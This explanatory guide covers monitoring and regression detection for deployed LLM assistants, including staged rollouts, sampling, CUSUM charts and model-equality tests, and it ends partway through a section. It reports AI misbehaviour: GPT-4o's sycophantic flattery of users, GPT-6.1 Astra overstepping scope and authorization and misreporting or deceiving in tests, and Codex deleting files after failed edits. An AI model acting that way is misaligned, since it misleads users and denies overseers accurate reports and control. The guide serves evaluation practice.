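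Checking an A/B test repeatedly causes more false alarms. If the shop checks once a day for ten days and stops the first time the p-value falls below 5%, it will reject about 19% of harmless versions (half of them for seeming better, if the test is two-sided). It should fix the number of answers in advance and judge the result at the 5% threshold only once, after collecting them all. It can also run a daily emergency check with a much stricter threshold, such as 0.1%.

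Some evidence also arrives late, however many answers the shop grades. A customer who hears "30 days" on day 10 may post the boots on day 20 and learn of the refusal a few days after that. A shop that relies on counting disputes therefore has to wait about two weeks at each stage, because the count will look fine until then. Anthropic's promised trial periods for Claude Code would allow for this kind of delay. Rare faults also take time to show up. A fault that affects one question in 10,000 appears twice a day at full traffic, but only once in ten days at 5%.

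### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI used expert testers, a large set of evaluations and an A/B test to check its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update still made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

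OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small training changes separately and then combining them in one model. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to raise. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

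The shop could have the same problem with three prompt edits that each make the assistant a little friendlier. To find out whether the edits interact, it can test the old version, all three edits together, and each of the three possible pairs. Grading those five runs would cost about $200.

OpenAI evaluated the combined model, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

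The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's unease. It launched because users in the test had responded well, and it later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable.

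That is much quicker than the weeks Anthropic needed to find its server faults a few months later, but OpenAI spent those two days watching after everyone already had the update. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so pausing the rollout at 5% of users would still have exposed about 25 million people to the model, and they would probably have complained about the same things. The pause would have helped only if staff had read those complaints, because the ratings in the A/B test had already come out in the model's favour.

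In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and says researchers are so used to trusting what they can measure that relying on a gut feeling seems risky.

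Nobody has published how often testers' unease about a release turns out to be unfounded, so it is easier to side with them in hindsight. Suppose one release in twenty is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of bad releases and 20% of good ones. Then only about 14% of the releases that worry them are bad. That is nearly three times the usual risk, but cancelling every such release would mean losing about six good ones for each bad one. A short hold makes more sense, long enough for somebody to write a test for what worries the testers. In this case, a few dozen prompts from users who were plainly mistaken might have been enough.

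OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It said it would block a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to improve its evaluations and A/B tests and to let some users try models early in an optional "alpha" phase. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said it would announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.

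### Why people may prefer the worse answer

A rating measures whether somebody liked an answer, and people can like false ones. Suppose half of the customers who ask the shop about the refund window are still within 14 days and the other half are on days 15 to 30, and that 80% of customers approve of a yes and 40% approve of a no. If the assistant applies the policy correctly, 60% of these customers approve. After the rebuild it says yes to all of them, and approval rises to 80%. Across all 20,000 questions, approval goes up by about two-thirds of a point, so the faulty index would score higher in an A/B test that used ratings.

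Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy tends to result when the same person writes a question and rates the answer. The shop's customers do both, and they want to keep their money. A staff member who checks the same reply against the policy has no such stake. A thumbs-down is still useful for finding conversations to read, as long as the shop doesn't use the ratings to choose between versions.

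In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help the shop, because a customer's opinion of the 30-day answer changes when the refund fails. It would help less when users never find out that an answer was wrong.

Usage figures, which OpenAI looked at alongside ratings in its A/B tests, have a similar weakness. An assistant can keep people coming back by being useful, but also by agreeing with them, ending every reply with another suggestion, or guessing when an honest "I don't know" might send them to a competitor. A company that releases only the versions that keep the most users will tend to select for all of these habits.

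Lambert talked to people who train model behaviour at leading AI companies and found that they weren't thinking about keeping users at all. This is evidence that OpenAI didn't make the model flattering on purpose, but A/B tests can select for flattery without anyone intending it. A better reason to doubt that this effect has been large is that each test gives only a yes or no on a whole version. Training directly on ratings, as OpenAI did for the April update, has a much stronger effect. The effect of A/B tests would grow if a company used them to choose among many versions.

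### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour. It had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release it, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. But Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done. The same article says The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception in tests than its predecessor.

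GPT-6.1 Astra was better at finishing work, so an average over all the tests might well have favoured it. OpenAI's practice also seems to have changed. In May 2025 the company wrote that the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and that it used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch.

Behaviour tests can therefore now block an OpenAI launch, but one case doesn't show that missing a fixed score blocks a launch automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing at the stage when only staff use a model, so it is at least a regular part of the process. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned what it did during tasks and how honestly it reported on them. OpenAI might not hold back a model that only flatters its users or gives more wrong answers about refund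 policies.

### What waiting costs

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it was not without a new model for long, as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed seven weeks later. Other safety measures burdened the company more. In August 2026 it paused some work on its models while Anthropic carried on, which could put the two on different release timetables, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for safety monitoring during development at 20%. Checks on answer quality need much less computing, but they delay good versions as well as bad ones.

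The shop can estimate whether the delay is worth it. Suppose a good release saves $300 a day by preventing errors. One release in twenty contains a fault as expensive as the refund error, and if every customer has that version, complaints expose the fault after three days. A staged rollout finds it by the end of the first stage. The average costs per release are then roughly:

| Plan | Faults | Delay to good versions | Grading | Total |
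|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | $1,800 | $0 | $0 | $1,800 |
| 5% for two days, every new answer graded | $60 | $540 | $280 | $880 |
| 5% for 18 days, a tenth graded | $540 | $4,870 | $280 | $5,690 |

The two-day rollout costs half as much as releasing at once, and the 18-day rollout costs three times as much. Both grade the same number of answers, so the shop gains nothing by spreading the grading over more days. False alarms add little to the cost. A harmless version would look significantly worse about 2.5% of the time, and if each false alarm wastes a day's work and delays the release by a day, that adds about $12 to the average release.

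Which plan costs less depends on how often releases go wrong. If only one in a hundred had such a fault, releasing at once would cost $360 on average and the two-day rollout about $860. With the shop's figures, the two plans cost the same when about one release in 40 is faulty. A new model probably carries more risk than that. A small prompt edit that has passed the full test set may carry less, in which case the shop can release it to everyone the same day.

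## Watching answers after release and tracing complaints to a cause

Answers can still get worse after a staged rollout ends. The shop's index rebuild ran every night, and a supplier can change a model at any time. So the shop also has to measure the answers customers are getting now. It can grade some of them, send known questions to the live system, or watch how customers react.

### Grading a daily sample

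Suppose the shop grades 200 random answers a day. A person who knows the policy would need about three hours and 20 minutes and cost $83, while a top reasoning model would cost about $16. About 20 of the 200 answers are wrong on an ordinary day, and about 26 are wrong after the rebuild.

That rise is hard to spot, because the daily count varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

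Most ordinary days therefore have between 12 and 28 wrong answers, and one day in ten has 26 or more. If the shop uses its judge model, which passes some wrong answers and fails some right ones, the number of answers it fails rises even less, from 23 to about 27.

The fault is obvious in the refund slice on the first day. About seven of the 200 answers concern the refund window. Normally at most one of them is wrong, but after the rebuild all seven are. The shop could set an alarm for four or more wrong answers out of seven, which would happen by chance about once a year. A random sample contains fewer than four refund questions on about one day in ten, so the shop should deliberately draw seven and correct for the extra weight, as it does with its test set. Similar alarms on 20 slices would produce a false alarm every two or three weeks, which is tolerable if checking one means reading seven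 answers.

Live questions have no answers written in advance, so the grader has to work out the right answer to each one from the current policy and the customer's order. Barking Iguana notes that a judge model can rate a live answer but has no earlier answer to the same question to compare it with.

### Rerunning fixed questions on the live system

Fixed questions solve that problem. In Barking Iguana's design for an invented freight company, a scheduled job sends 60 of 600 test questions to the live assistant every hour, with some from each category. The questions take the same route as a customer's, through the same index and model. An extra run starts as soon as the document index finishes updating. In this fictional example, the designer puts the time to detect a bad update at six minutes, down from three days. The shop could expect a similar gain, because its refund questions would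 fail in the first run after the rebuild.

The job first checks whether the source links work and how closely each answer resembles one recorded when the assistant was working well. It then saves money by having a judge model grade only the suspicious answers and a random sample of the rest. The job also asks each question three times, because answers may become inconsistent before their average quality falls.

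A separate script runs every five minutes and checks only that the assistant works at all. If the check fails twice in a row, someone gets a call. A drop in the moving average of the quality scores opens a ticket instead, because an engineer woken at night could do little about it until the office opens and would probably switch the alarm off.

Barking Iguana also recommends marking every model change, prompt change and index update on the same timeline as the scores. In the story, two changes reach the freight company on the same morning. The index update breaks source links and affects only questions about tariffs, while a new build of the model makes answers more cautious in every category. On a single chart of average quality, the two problems would look like one decline.

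Fixed questions can reveal only the failures that the team thought to test for, but they don't change with the season. If the shop's live score falls in December while its score on the fixed questions stays the same, customers are probably asking harder questions. If both scores fall, the assistant has probably changed. The shop has to tag the test requests to keep them out of its usage figures.

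### Ratings, corrections and requests for a person

Customers' reactions cost almost nothing to collect. Ratings arrive immediately, but only from customers who choose to leave one, and the refund fault would raise the ratings. The shop can also count how often customers rephrase a question, correct the assistant or ask for a person.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how users reacted to replies in two public collections of chatbot conversations. They labelled every user message after the first in just over 100 conversations. More than half of the messages in the later turns contained feedback on the previous reply. Most of this feedback was negative, although much of that was mild, such as a request to label a chart's axis. Praise was rare, and some of it was for replies that complied with requests the model should have refused.

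As an automatic detector of this feedback, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, caught only 36% of the messages that contained it, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better. Even a poor detector can reveal a change if it misses about the same share every week.

Corrections are particularly useful because they can point to errors that a judge model would pass. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers, such as by changing a database command to delete every user instead of only inactive ones. They then asked a model to improve each answer, once with a simulated user's correction and once without. Among the answers that a strong model could repair only with the correction, a judge model preferred the repaired version just 55% of the time.

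With corrections from real conversations, the figure was 34% for the strong model and 54% for a weaker one. These figures are less certain because the automatic check on whether an error had been fixed agreed poorly with human reviewers on the real conversations (κ = 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). Still, a team that uses a judge model to filter corrections may discard some of the best ones.

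Many corrections reflect only what one person wants. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't found a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort the real feedback, and it classified 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the model's classifications.

These reactions would be a good sign of the freight company's vague answers, because a customer who gets a vague reply tends to ask again. The shop's refund fault would be harder to detect this way, because it gives customers nothing to correct. Requests for a person might even fall, since fewer customers would be told "no" and argue. Those requests can also rise for a good reason, if a new version passes more doubtful questions to staff.

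| Signal | When the refund fault appears | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions on the live system | In the first run after the rebuild | Covers only failures the team thought of |
| Daily graded sample, by slice | The next day | Depends on the grader; misses rare faults |
| Ratings | Never; approval rises | Few people vote, and they reward pleasing answers |
| Repeated questions and corrections | Hardly at all | Mixes errors with personal preferences |
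| Requests for a person | After the shop starts refusing returns | Also rise when the assistant is more cautious |
| Complaints and disputes | About two weeks later | Come only from people who discover the error |

### Sampling under privacy limits

A random sample of conversations will include messages from people who never agreed to have them read. The shop can remove names and order numbers, let only a few trained staff see the sample, and delete it after a month. If the shop also removed the delivery date, the grader couldn't judge whether a refund answer is right, so the shop could replace the date with the number of days since delivery.

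If a company reads only the conversations that users submit as feedback, it sees only the problems that users noticed. Confident wrong answers will be rare in that sample because users are less likely to notice them. Relying on this kind of sample was part of Anthropic's difficulty with its server faults in 2025.

A model can also read the conversations and report only totals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model judged from each transcript whether the user had succeeded, and looked for supporting evidence such as passing tests or the user confirming that the work was done. Where possible, Anthropic compared the model's labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes.

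Any bias in what users write also biases the method's results. Managers had slightly higher rates of confirmed success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more likely to say when they got what they asked for. A shop that counted "thanks, that's sorted" as success would have the same problem, and customers given a false refund date would be among the most likely to write it.

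### Charting slow changes

Tracking slices exposes a fault concentrated in one kind of question. If every kind of answer gets slightly worse, the shop has only the daily total, which barely moves. It can still detect the change by adding up each day's excess above the usual level on a cumulative-sum chart. Statistician E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954 for inspecting factory output.

The shop expects 20 wrong answers in 200 and wants to detect a rise to 26, so it uses the midpoint, 23, as its reference. Each day it calculates

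S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + wrong answers today − 23)

On ordinary days the sum loses three on average, so it stays near zero. After a 3-point drop in accuracy, it gains three a day on average. Suppose the five days after a change have 27, 24, 29, 22 and 30 wrong answers. The running sum is then 4, 5, 11, 10 and 17. With a limit of 15, the chart triggers an alarm on the fifth day, although no single day's count looked alarming.

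A higher limit means fewer false alarms and a longer wait. The table gives approximate averages, assuming independent answers and perfect grading.

| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a fall from 90% to 87% |
|---|---|---|
| 33 or more wrong answers in one day | 1 year | 11 days |
| Running sum above 10 | 4 months | 4 days |
| Running sum above 15 | 1½ years | 6 days |
| Running sum above 20 | 7 years | 7–8 days |

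With a limit of 15, the chart is faster than the one-day rule and gives fewer false alarms. But six days of a 3-point drop still means 3,600 extra wrong answers. The chart would take about seven weeks to detect a 1-point drop, because the average would then be 22 wrong answers, which is below the reference of 23. The shop could lower the reference to 21, but it would then need a higher limit to keep false alarms rare.

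The expected 20 has to come from a period when the shop knows the assistant was working well. If the shop recalculated it every month from recent results, a slow decline would raise the baseline along with the count, and the chart might never trigger an alarm. Changes in traffic before Christmas can also cause false alarms, so the shop should check the fixed questions before looking for a fault.

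### From an alarm to a cause

If the harm is serious and a good earlier version exists, the shop should roll back before it understands the fault. It first has to copy the live index, settings and logs, because the rollback may destroy that evidence. The rollback also helps narrow down the cause. If the refund answers become correct again, the cause is in the differences between the two versions. If they stay wrong, the cause is probably something the shop didn't restore, such as the supplier's model or the courier's data.

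Next, the team needs cases that reproduce the fault. A useful case includes the exact question, the earlier messages, the release number and the right answer. Anthropic said that users who sent such examples, through its feedback command or in public posts, ultimately allowed it to fix the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. Because answers vary, the team should run each case several times. A fault that appears in one attempt out of five on average has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts.

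Microsoft's *Track quality over time*, a guide for product teams, recommends rerunning the same prompts and looking for clusters of failures in one type of prompt or situation. It treats one-off failures as noise. That works for a fixed set of questions, but it would have discarded Anthropic's misrouted requests, which at first made up fewer than one in a hundred requests. An odd failure is worth keeping on file in case another customer reports it.

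The engineers should reproduce the fault on the public version, using an ordinary customer account, because staff often have newer features and different settings. Anthropic's internal experiments made its caching bug harder to find.

With a reproducible case, the team can undo one change at a time. Suppose the shop has changed its index, its prompt and a tool description since the last good day. It restores each one while leaving the other two as they are, and asks about refunds again. Only the old index will bring back the 14-day answer. If there are 16 dated changes, the team can restore the version from halfway through the list, see which half contains the fault, and repeat. This takes four tests if a single change caused the fault.

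Sometimes a change does harm only when combined with others. Anthropic writes that the word limit it added to Claude Code's prompt hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". Testing the limit on an older prompt might not have revealed the problem, so the useful experiment was to remove it from the complete current prompt.

Rerunning old versions of the application helps check the complaints. If an old version now fails a case that it passed last month, something outside the application has changed. If the old and new versions both score as well as they did last month, either the tests are missing the problem or the answers haven't got worse. If complaints continue after a fix, there may be a second fault, as there was in both of Anthropic's incidents.

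### OpenAI's Codex investigation, October 2025

OpenAI went through most of these steps when users said that Codex, its coding tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) is the Codex team's account of the investigation. Public complaints had been increasing since around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. The team did not immediately find support for them in its own use of the tool or in its top-line product metrics. It concluded that it didn't understand the reports well enough and assigned some of its best engineers to them full time.

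The team first set out to get better reports. A new version of the feedback command let users classify a result as good, bad or a bug and describe it in their own words. Engineers could trace a reported conversation through OpenAI's systems to the exact hardware that produced it. They were soon triaging more than 100 reports a day.

OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as outside users and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on or off for some users. It was removing another 80. Sixty independent switches allow more than a billion billion combinations, so two users with the same version of Codex may be running noticeably different software. A small group then spent the working week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

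It found several real problems:

- **Older hardware.** The team trained a statistical model to predict whether users kept using Codex from details of their requests, including the time of day, the software version and the hardware. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Both gave some sign of slightly worse performance on older machines, and OpenAI took those out of service.

- **Repeated summarising.** When a conversation nearly fills the space the model can read, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. A growing share of sessions were doing this, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary in a session. OpenAI changed the software to avoid summaries of summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

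- **A sampling bug.** A fault in the software that restricts which tokens the model may choose sometimes made it switch languages in the middle of an answer. One English explanation ended in Korean. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a run of 500 test questions would have contained about one affected answer.

- **Risky file edits.** When the model failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again. If something interrupted it between the two steps, the file was gone.

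Engineers also reviewed over 100 code changes to the interface between Codex and the model, and compared the raw input sent by versions from several months. They found two extra line breaks, which didn't affect performance. They ran evaluations on every version of the command-line tool since 0.40 and on two months of prompt changes, and found no regression. Users had complained that tasks took too long, although average response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model had been retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits.

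The team found no single large fault that explained a steady decline. It pointed to a combination of these smaller problems and changes in how people used Codex. For example, users were connecting more outside tools, while OpenAI's evaluations favoured simple setups.

The account doesn't estimate how much each problem contributed, and the company was investigating its own product. Without the evaluations, the link between hardware and continued use would be weak evidence, because a model that includes so many details will pick up some patterns by chance. But the investigation shows that complaints can be partly right even when the main metrics are steady. A bug in one session out of 400 hardly changes an average, but users will report an answer that is half in Korean.

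### The Claude Code audit and the Gemini poll

Complaints vary greatly in how much evidence they contain. The April 2026 audit of Claude Code is among the most detailed that any user has published. Stella Laurenzo filed it on GitHub, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as an AMD executive. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits the data analysis to Ben Vanik. The full text, which benvanik (2026) posted as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, covers sessions from 30 January to 1 April.

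| Measure | 30 January – 12 February | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

By the last week of March, interruptions had reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls. The user also used "please" about half as often after 8 March. The audit suggests that Anthropic could watch for such signs across all its users as an early warning.

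The audit has serious weaknesses as a measurement. Claude wrote it from one user's logs and ended it with a plea for the return of its "ability to think". The user also went from running one to three sessions at once in February to five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The sample from the good period is also small. Its 72 unread edits were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the later period.

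The audit attributed the problem to the model reasoning less before acting. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that one of the changes it cited only hid the reasoning from view. The saved logs no longer contained the reasoning, so Claude might have concluded there was none. He acknowledged two changes that could have affected the results. On 9 February Anthropic had begun letting the model decide how long to reason, and in early March it had lowered the default effort. The audit's author answered that the problem continued even with effort set to maximum and the February change switched off.

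Anthropic's later account confirmed that Claude Code had faults, and InfoQ judged that the audit's symptoms closely matched the three causes Anthropic named. The dates match less well. The number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of those causes was introduced. The caching bug appeared in the last week of the logs, and the word limit came after the logs ended. The audit is therefore good evidence that the tool behaved differently for this user, but weak evidence about why. The February decline may come from the change to reasoning, a change in the user's work, or something neither side has identified.

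A poll contains much less information. Walker (2026) reported in November 2026, in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore*, that over 60% of more than 1,200 voters on the Android Authority website thought Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. Just under 20% said it hadn't, 14.6% weren't sure and 5.6% didn't use it. These four groups account for all the votes, so the poll apparently had no separate option for readers who thought Gemini had improved.

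People chose whether to vote in the poll, and the site had already covered Reddit threads about Gemini getting "dumber". Suppose only 30% of the site's Gemini users think it has declined, but they are four times as likely to vote as the others. The poll would then show 63%, and a larger poll would have the same bias.

Android Authority's poll records people's impressions but not the questions they asked, the answers they got or the dates, so nobody could use it to find a fault or rule one out. The early complaints about Claude Code on Reddit were often just as vague, but Willison (2026) concluded after Anthropic's account that they were "grounded in real problems". Google could learn more by rerunning old questions on its current system than from another thousand votes. Android Authority could at least repeat the poll every month, since a sudden rise would be more informative than one high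 figure.

### How an unchanged product can seem worse

Expectations often rise after a launch. In the Hacker News thread under bcherny's post, one user argued that people had made the same complaint since GPT-4 without producing evidence, even though they could check their old conversations. Another replied that Claude Code had recently done much worse on nearly the same task than it had two weeks earlier. Such a comparison is better evidence than a general impression, but two attempts can differ by chance.

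People also give a tool harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose a coding assistant succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. If one-fifth of a user's tasks are hard, it will succeed 90% of the time. If the share of hard tasks rises to three-fifths, the success rate falls to 80%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, the estimated value of the average task rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimate is based on what freelancers would charge, so it measures difficulty only roughly. Success rates rose over the same period, so more ambitious work doesn't always produce more failures. But the March and April faults also occurred in that period, which means a rising success rate doesn't prove that nothing broke.

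A user can separate the two explanations by saving a few tasks and repeating them later, several times each. The shop can compare scores within slices. If accuracy on simple refund questions is steady and customers are asking more about gifts and late deliveries, the questions have changed. If answers to simple refund questions have become worse, harder questions in other slices can't be the reason.

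### Why companies dismiss true reports

A company with many users receives complaints every day, whether or not anything has changed. If a million people each ask ten questions a day and 90% of the answers are right, about 70,000 of them will get three or more wrong answers each day. Some will conclude that the product has got worse, and their complaints can make reports of a real regression hard to spot, as happened at first with Claude Code.

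The company's own evidence can also make users look mistaken. Evaluations may miss the fault, and employees may be using a version without it. If there are several causes, different users describe different symptoms. The company also has a commercial motive to dismiss complaints, since admitting a decline gives customers a reason to leave.

According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong. Executives later attributed the performance issues to changes made to reduce waiting times and respond to feedback about token use, and said the company had announced both changes in its public log. Anthropic did not describe the three mistakes until late April. By then some customers had cancelled, and several said they felt "gaslit". One of them, Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai, wrote that such replies "make you start questioning the quality of your own work". Users who doubt themselves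 may stop sending the examples engineers need. Anthropic disputes that it lacked transparency and points to the detail in its account of the mistakes.

The shop can avoid much of this argument by comparing the number of complaints on each topic with the usual number. If it normally gets three complaints a day about refund dates and today gets ten, chance alone would produce a count that high about once in 900 days. The shop should investigate even if its dashboards look normal. Because it logs a release number with every reply, a support worker who hears "your assistant told me 30 days" can find the conversation, see that the customer is right and pass the case to the engineers that afternoon.

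## Detecting changes made by the model supplier

The shop rents its model, so some changes that reach its customers never appear in its own release log. The supplier may announce a new model and let the shop decide when to switch. It may retire the old model, which forces the shop to switch by a certain date. It may also change something without changing the model's name, and then the shop finds out only by measuring.

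When a supplier retires a model, it may turn off the old name, so every request fails and the health check catches the problem within minutes. If it redirects the old name to a newer model instead, requests still succeed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, did this in January 2026, when it pointed the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at an entirely different model twice the size. Together AI listed the redirect in its public changelog, but a developer who didn't read it would have been switched to the new model without an error message.

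### What a pinned version promises

A pinned version is a dated or numbered model name that the supplier says will keep pointing to the same model. The supplier can switch an unpinned name to a newer version at any time. Pinning lets the shop choose when to upgrade, test the new model first, and go back to the old one if it performs poorly.

A supplier's promise to keep a model unchanged usually doesn't cover the serving stack. In 2025, for example, faults in Anthropic's servers made answers worse even though the model names hadn't changed. The promise also ends when the supplier retires the model. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to a policy quoted in a discussion of *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong.

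People in that discussion disagreed about how far to trust a pinned name. The post's author had used an AI model to audit ten suppliers, and Anthropic lost marks for giving no written guarantee that a dated name always means the same model. Tim Hua, a commenter, thought this absurd and offered to bet $100 to $1 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon would not degrade or swap a model, barring unexpected issues. Another commenter described a prompt that Claude always answered correctly on Amazon's cloud but only about 70% of the time on Anthropic's own API. Hua replied that he had meant deliberate changes. He may well be right about those, but an accidental change harms the shop's customers just as much.

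### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

The best-known claim that a supplier had made its model worse concerned GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's replies that ran as given and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Many users who already believed that GPT-4 was getting worse took the paper as proof.

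In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that the earlier paper showed a change in behaviour, which readers had mistaken for a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, which takes months and which suppliers don't repeat for the same model. Suppliers regularly use cheaper training afterwards to change how the model responds. In the programming test, the June version of GPT-4 had added formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running, and the test did not check whether the code between them was correct.

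The prime-number test had a different weakness. In the first edition of the paper, every number tested was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime. They found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so neither was doing the arithmetic.

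Chen and colleagues revised the paper, and the new results partly support each side. Once they removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the programming problems, up from 52% for the March version. It had become better at programming but worse at following the instruction to return only code. They also added 500 non-prime numbers to the prime-number test. The June version scored about 50% because it called nearly every number non-prime. The March version scored 84%, which it couldn't have done by always guessing "prime".

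The two studies' results probably conflict because they tested different numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could apparently identify many of these as non-prime when it wrote out its reasoning. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

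So GPT-4 had got worse at this task in practice, even if the ability was still there. A developer whose program ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen it fail nine times out of ten in June, and could have fixed the problem by stripping out the marks. After a supplier's change, a new prompt or a small change to the code is therefore worth trying before giving up on the model.

The March and June models had separate dated names, so the study did not show OpenAI changing a pinned version. Developers could stay on the March model, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months.

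### Comparing samples of text

Chen and colleagues needed questions with known answers, but a developer who only wants to know whether a model has changed can compare two samples of its output without grading either. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The developer sends a set of prompts, several times each, to a trusted copy of the model or to the same service at an earlier date, then sends the same prompts to the service under test.

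A program compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which their characters match. If the model is the same, replies from the two samples should resemble each other as much as replies within one sample do. The distance between the samples is

distance = average match within the old sample + average match within the new sample − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose each reply is a single number. The old model answers "14" 90% of the time and "30" 10% of the time, and the new model gives each answer half the time. Two replies from the old model match 82% of the time, two from the new model match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. For two identical models it would be zero, apart from chance variation.

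Gao and colleagues tried the test on models that they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise their text). With 25 prompts and ten replies to each, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time. They then tested 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model) run by nine companies in the summer of 2024. All served Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta publishes. Eleven endpoints gave different output from Meta's originals. On one measure, the output of Perplexity's copy of a small Llama model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

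A large distance between two endpoints doesn't necessarily mean that one gives worse answers. On programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns that a pass can't certify that a reseller is serving the real model, because it covers only the prompts tested.

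A developer can also compare simpler features of the text, such as its emotional tone or range of vocabulary. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) used a standard test of whether two sets of such measurements have the same distribution, and could tell several older OpenAI models apart. But it used thousands of reviews, news stories and tweets generated by each model, which is a lot of text for a check that should run every day.

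### Tracking token probabilities

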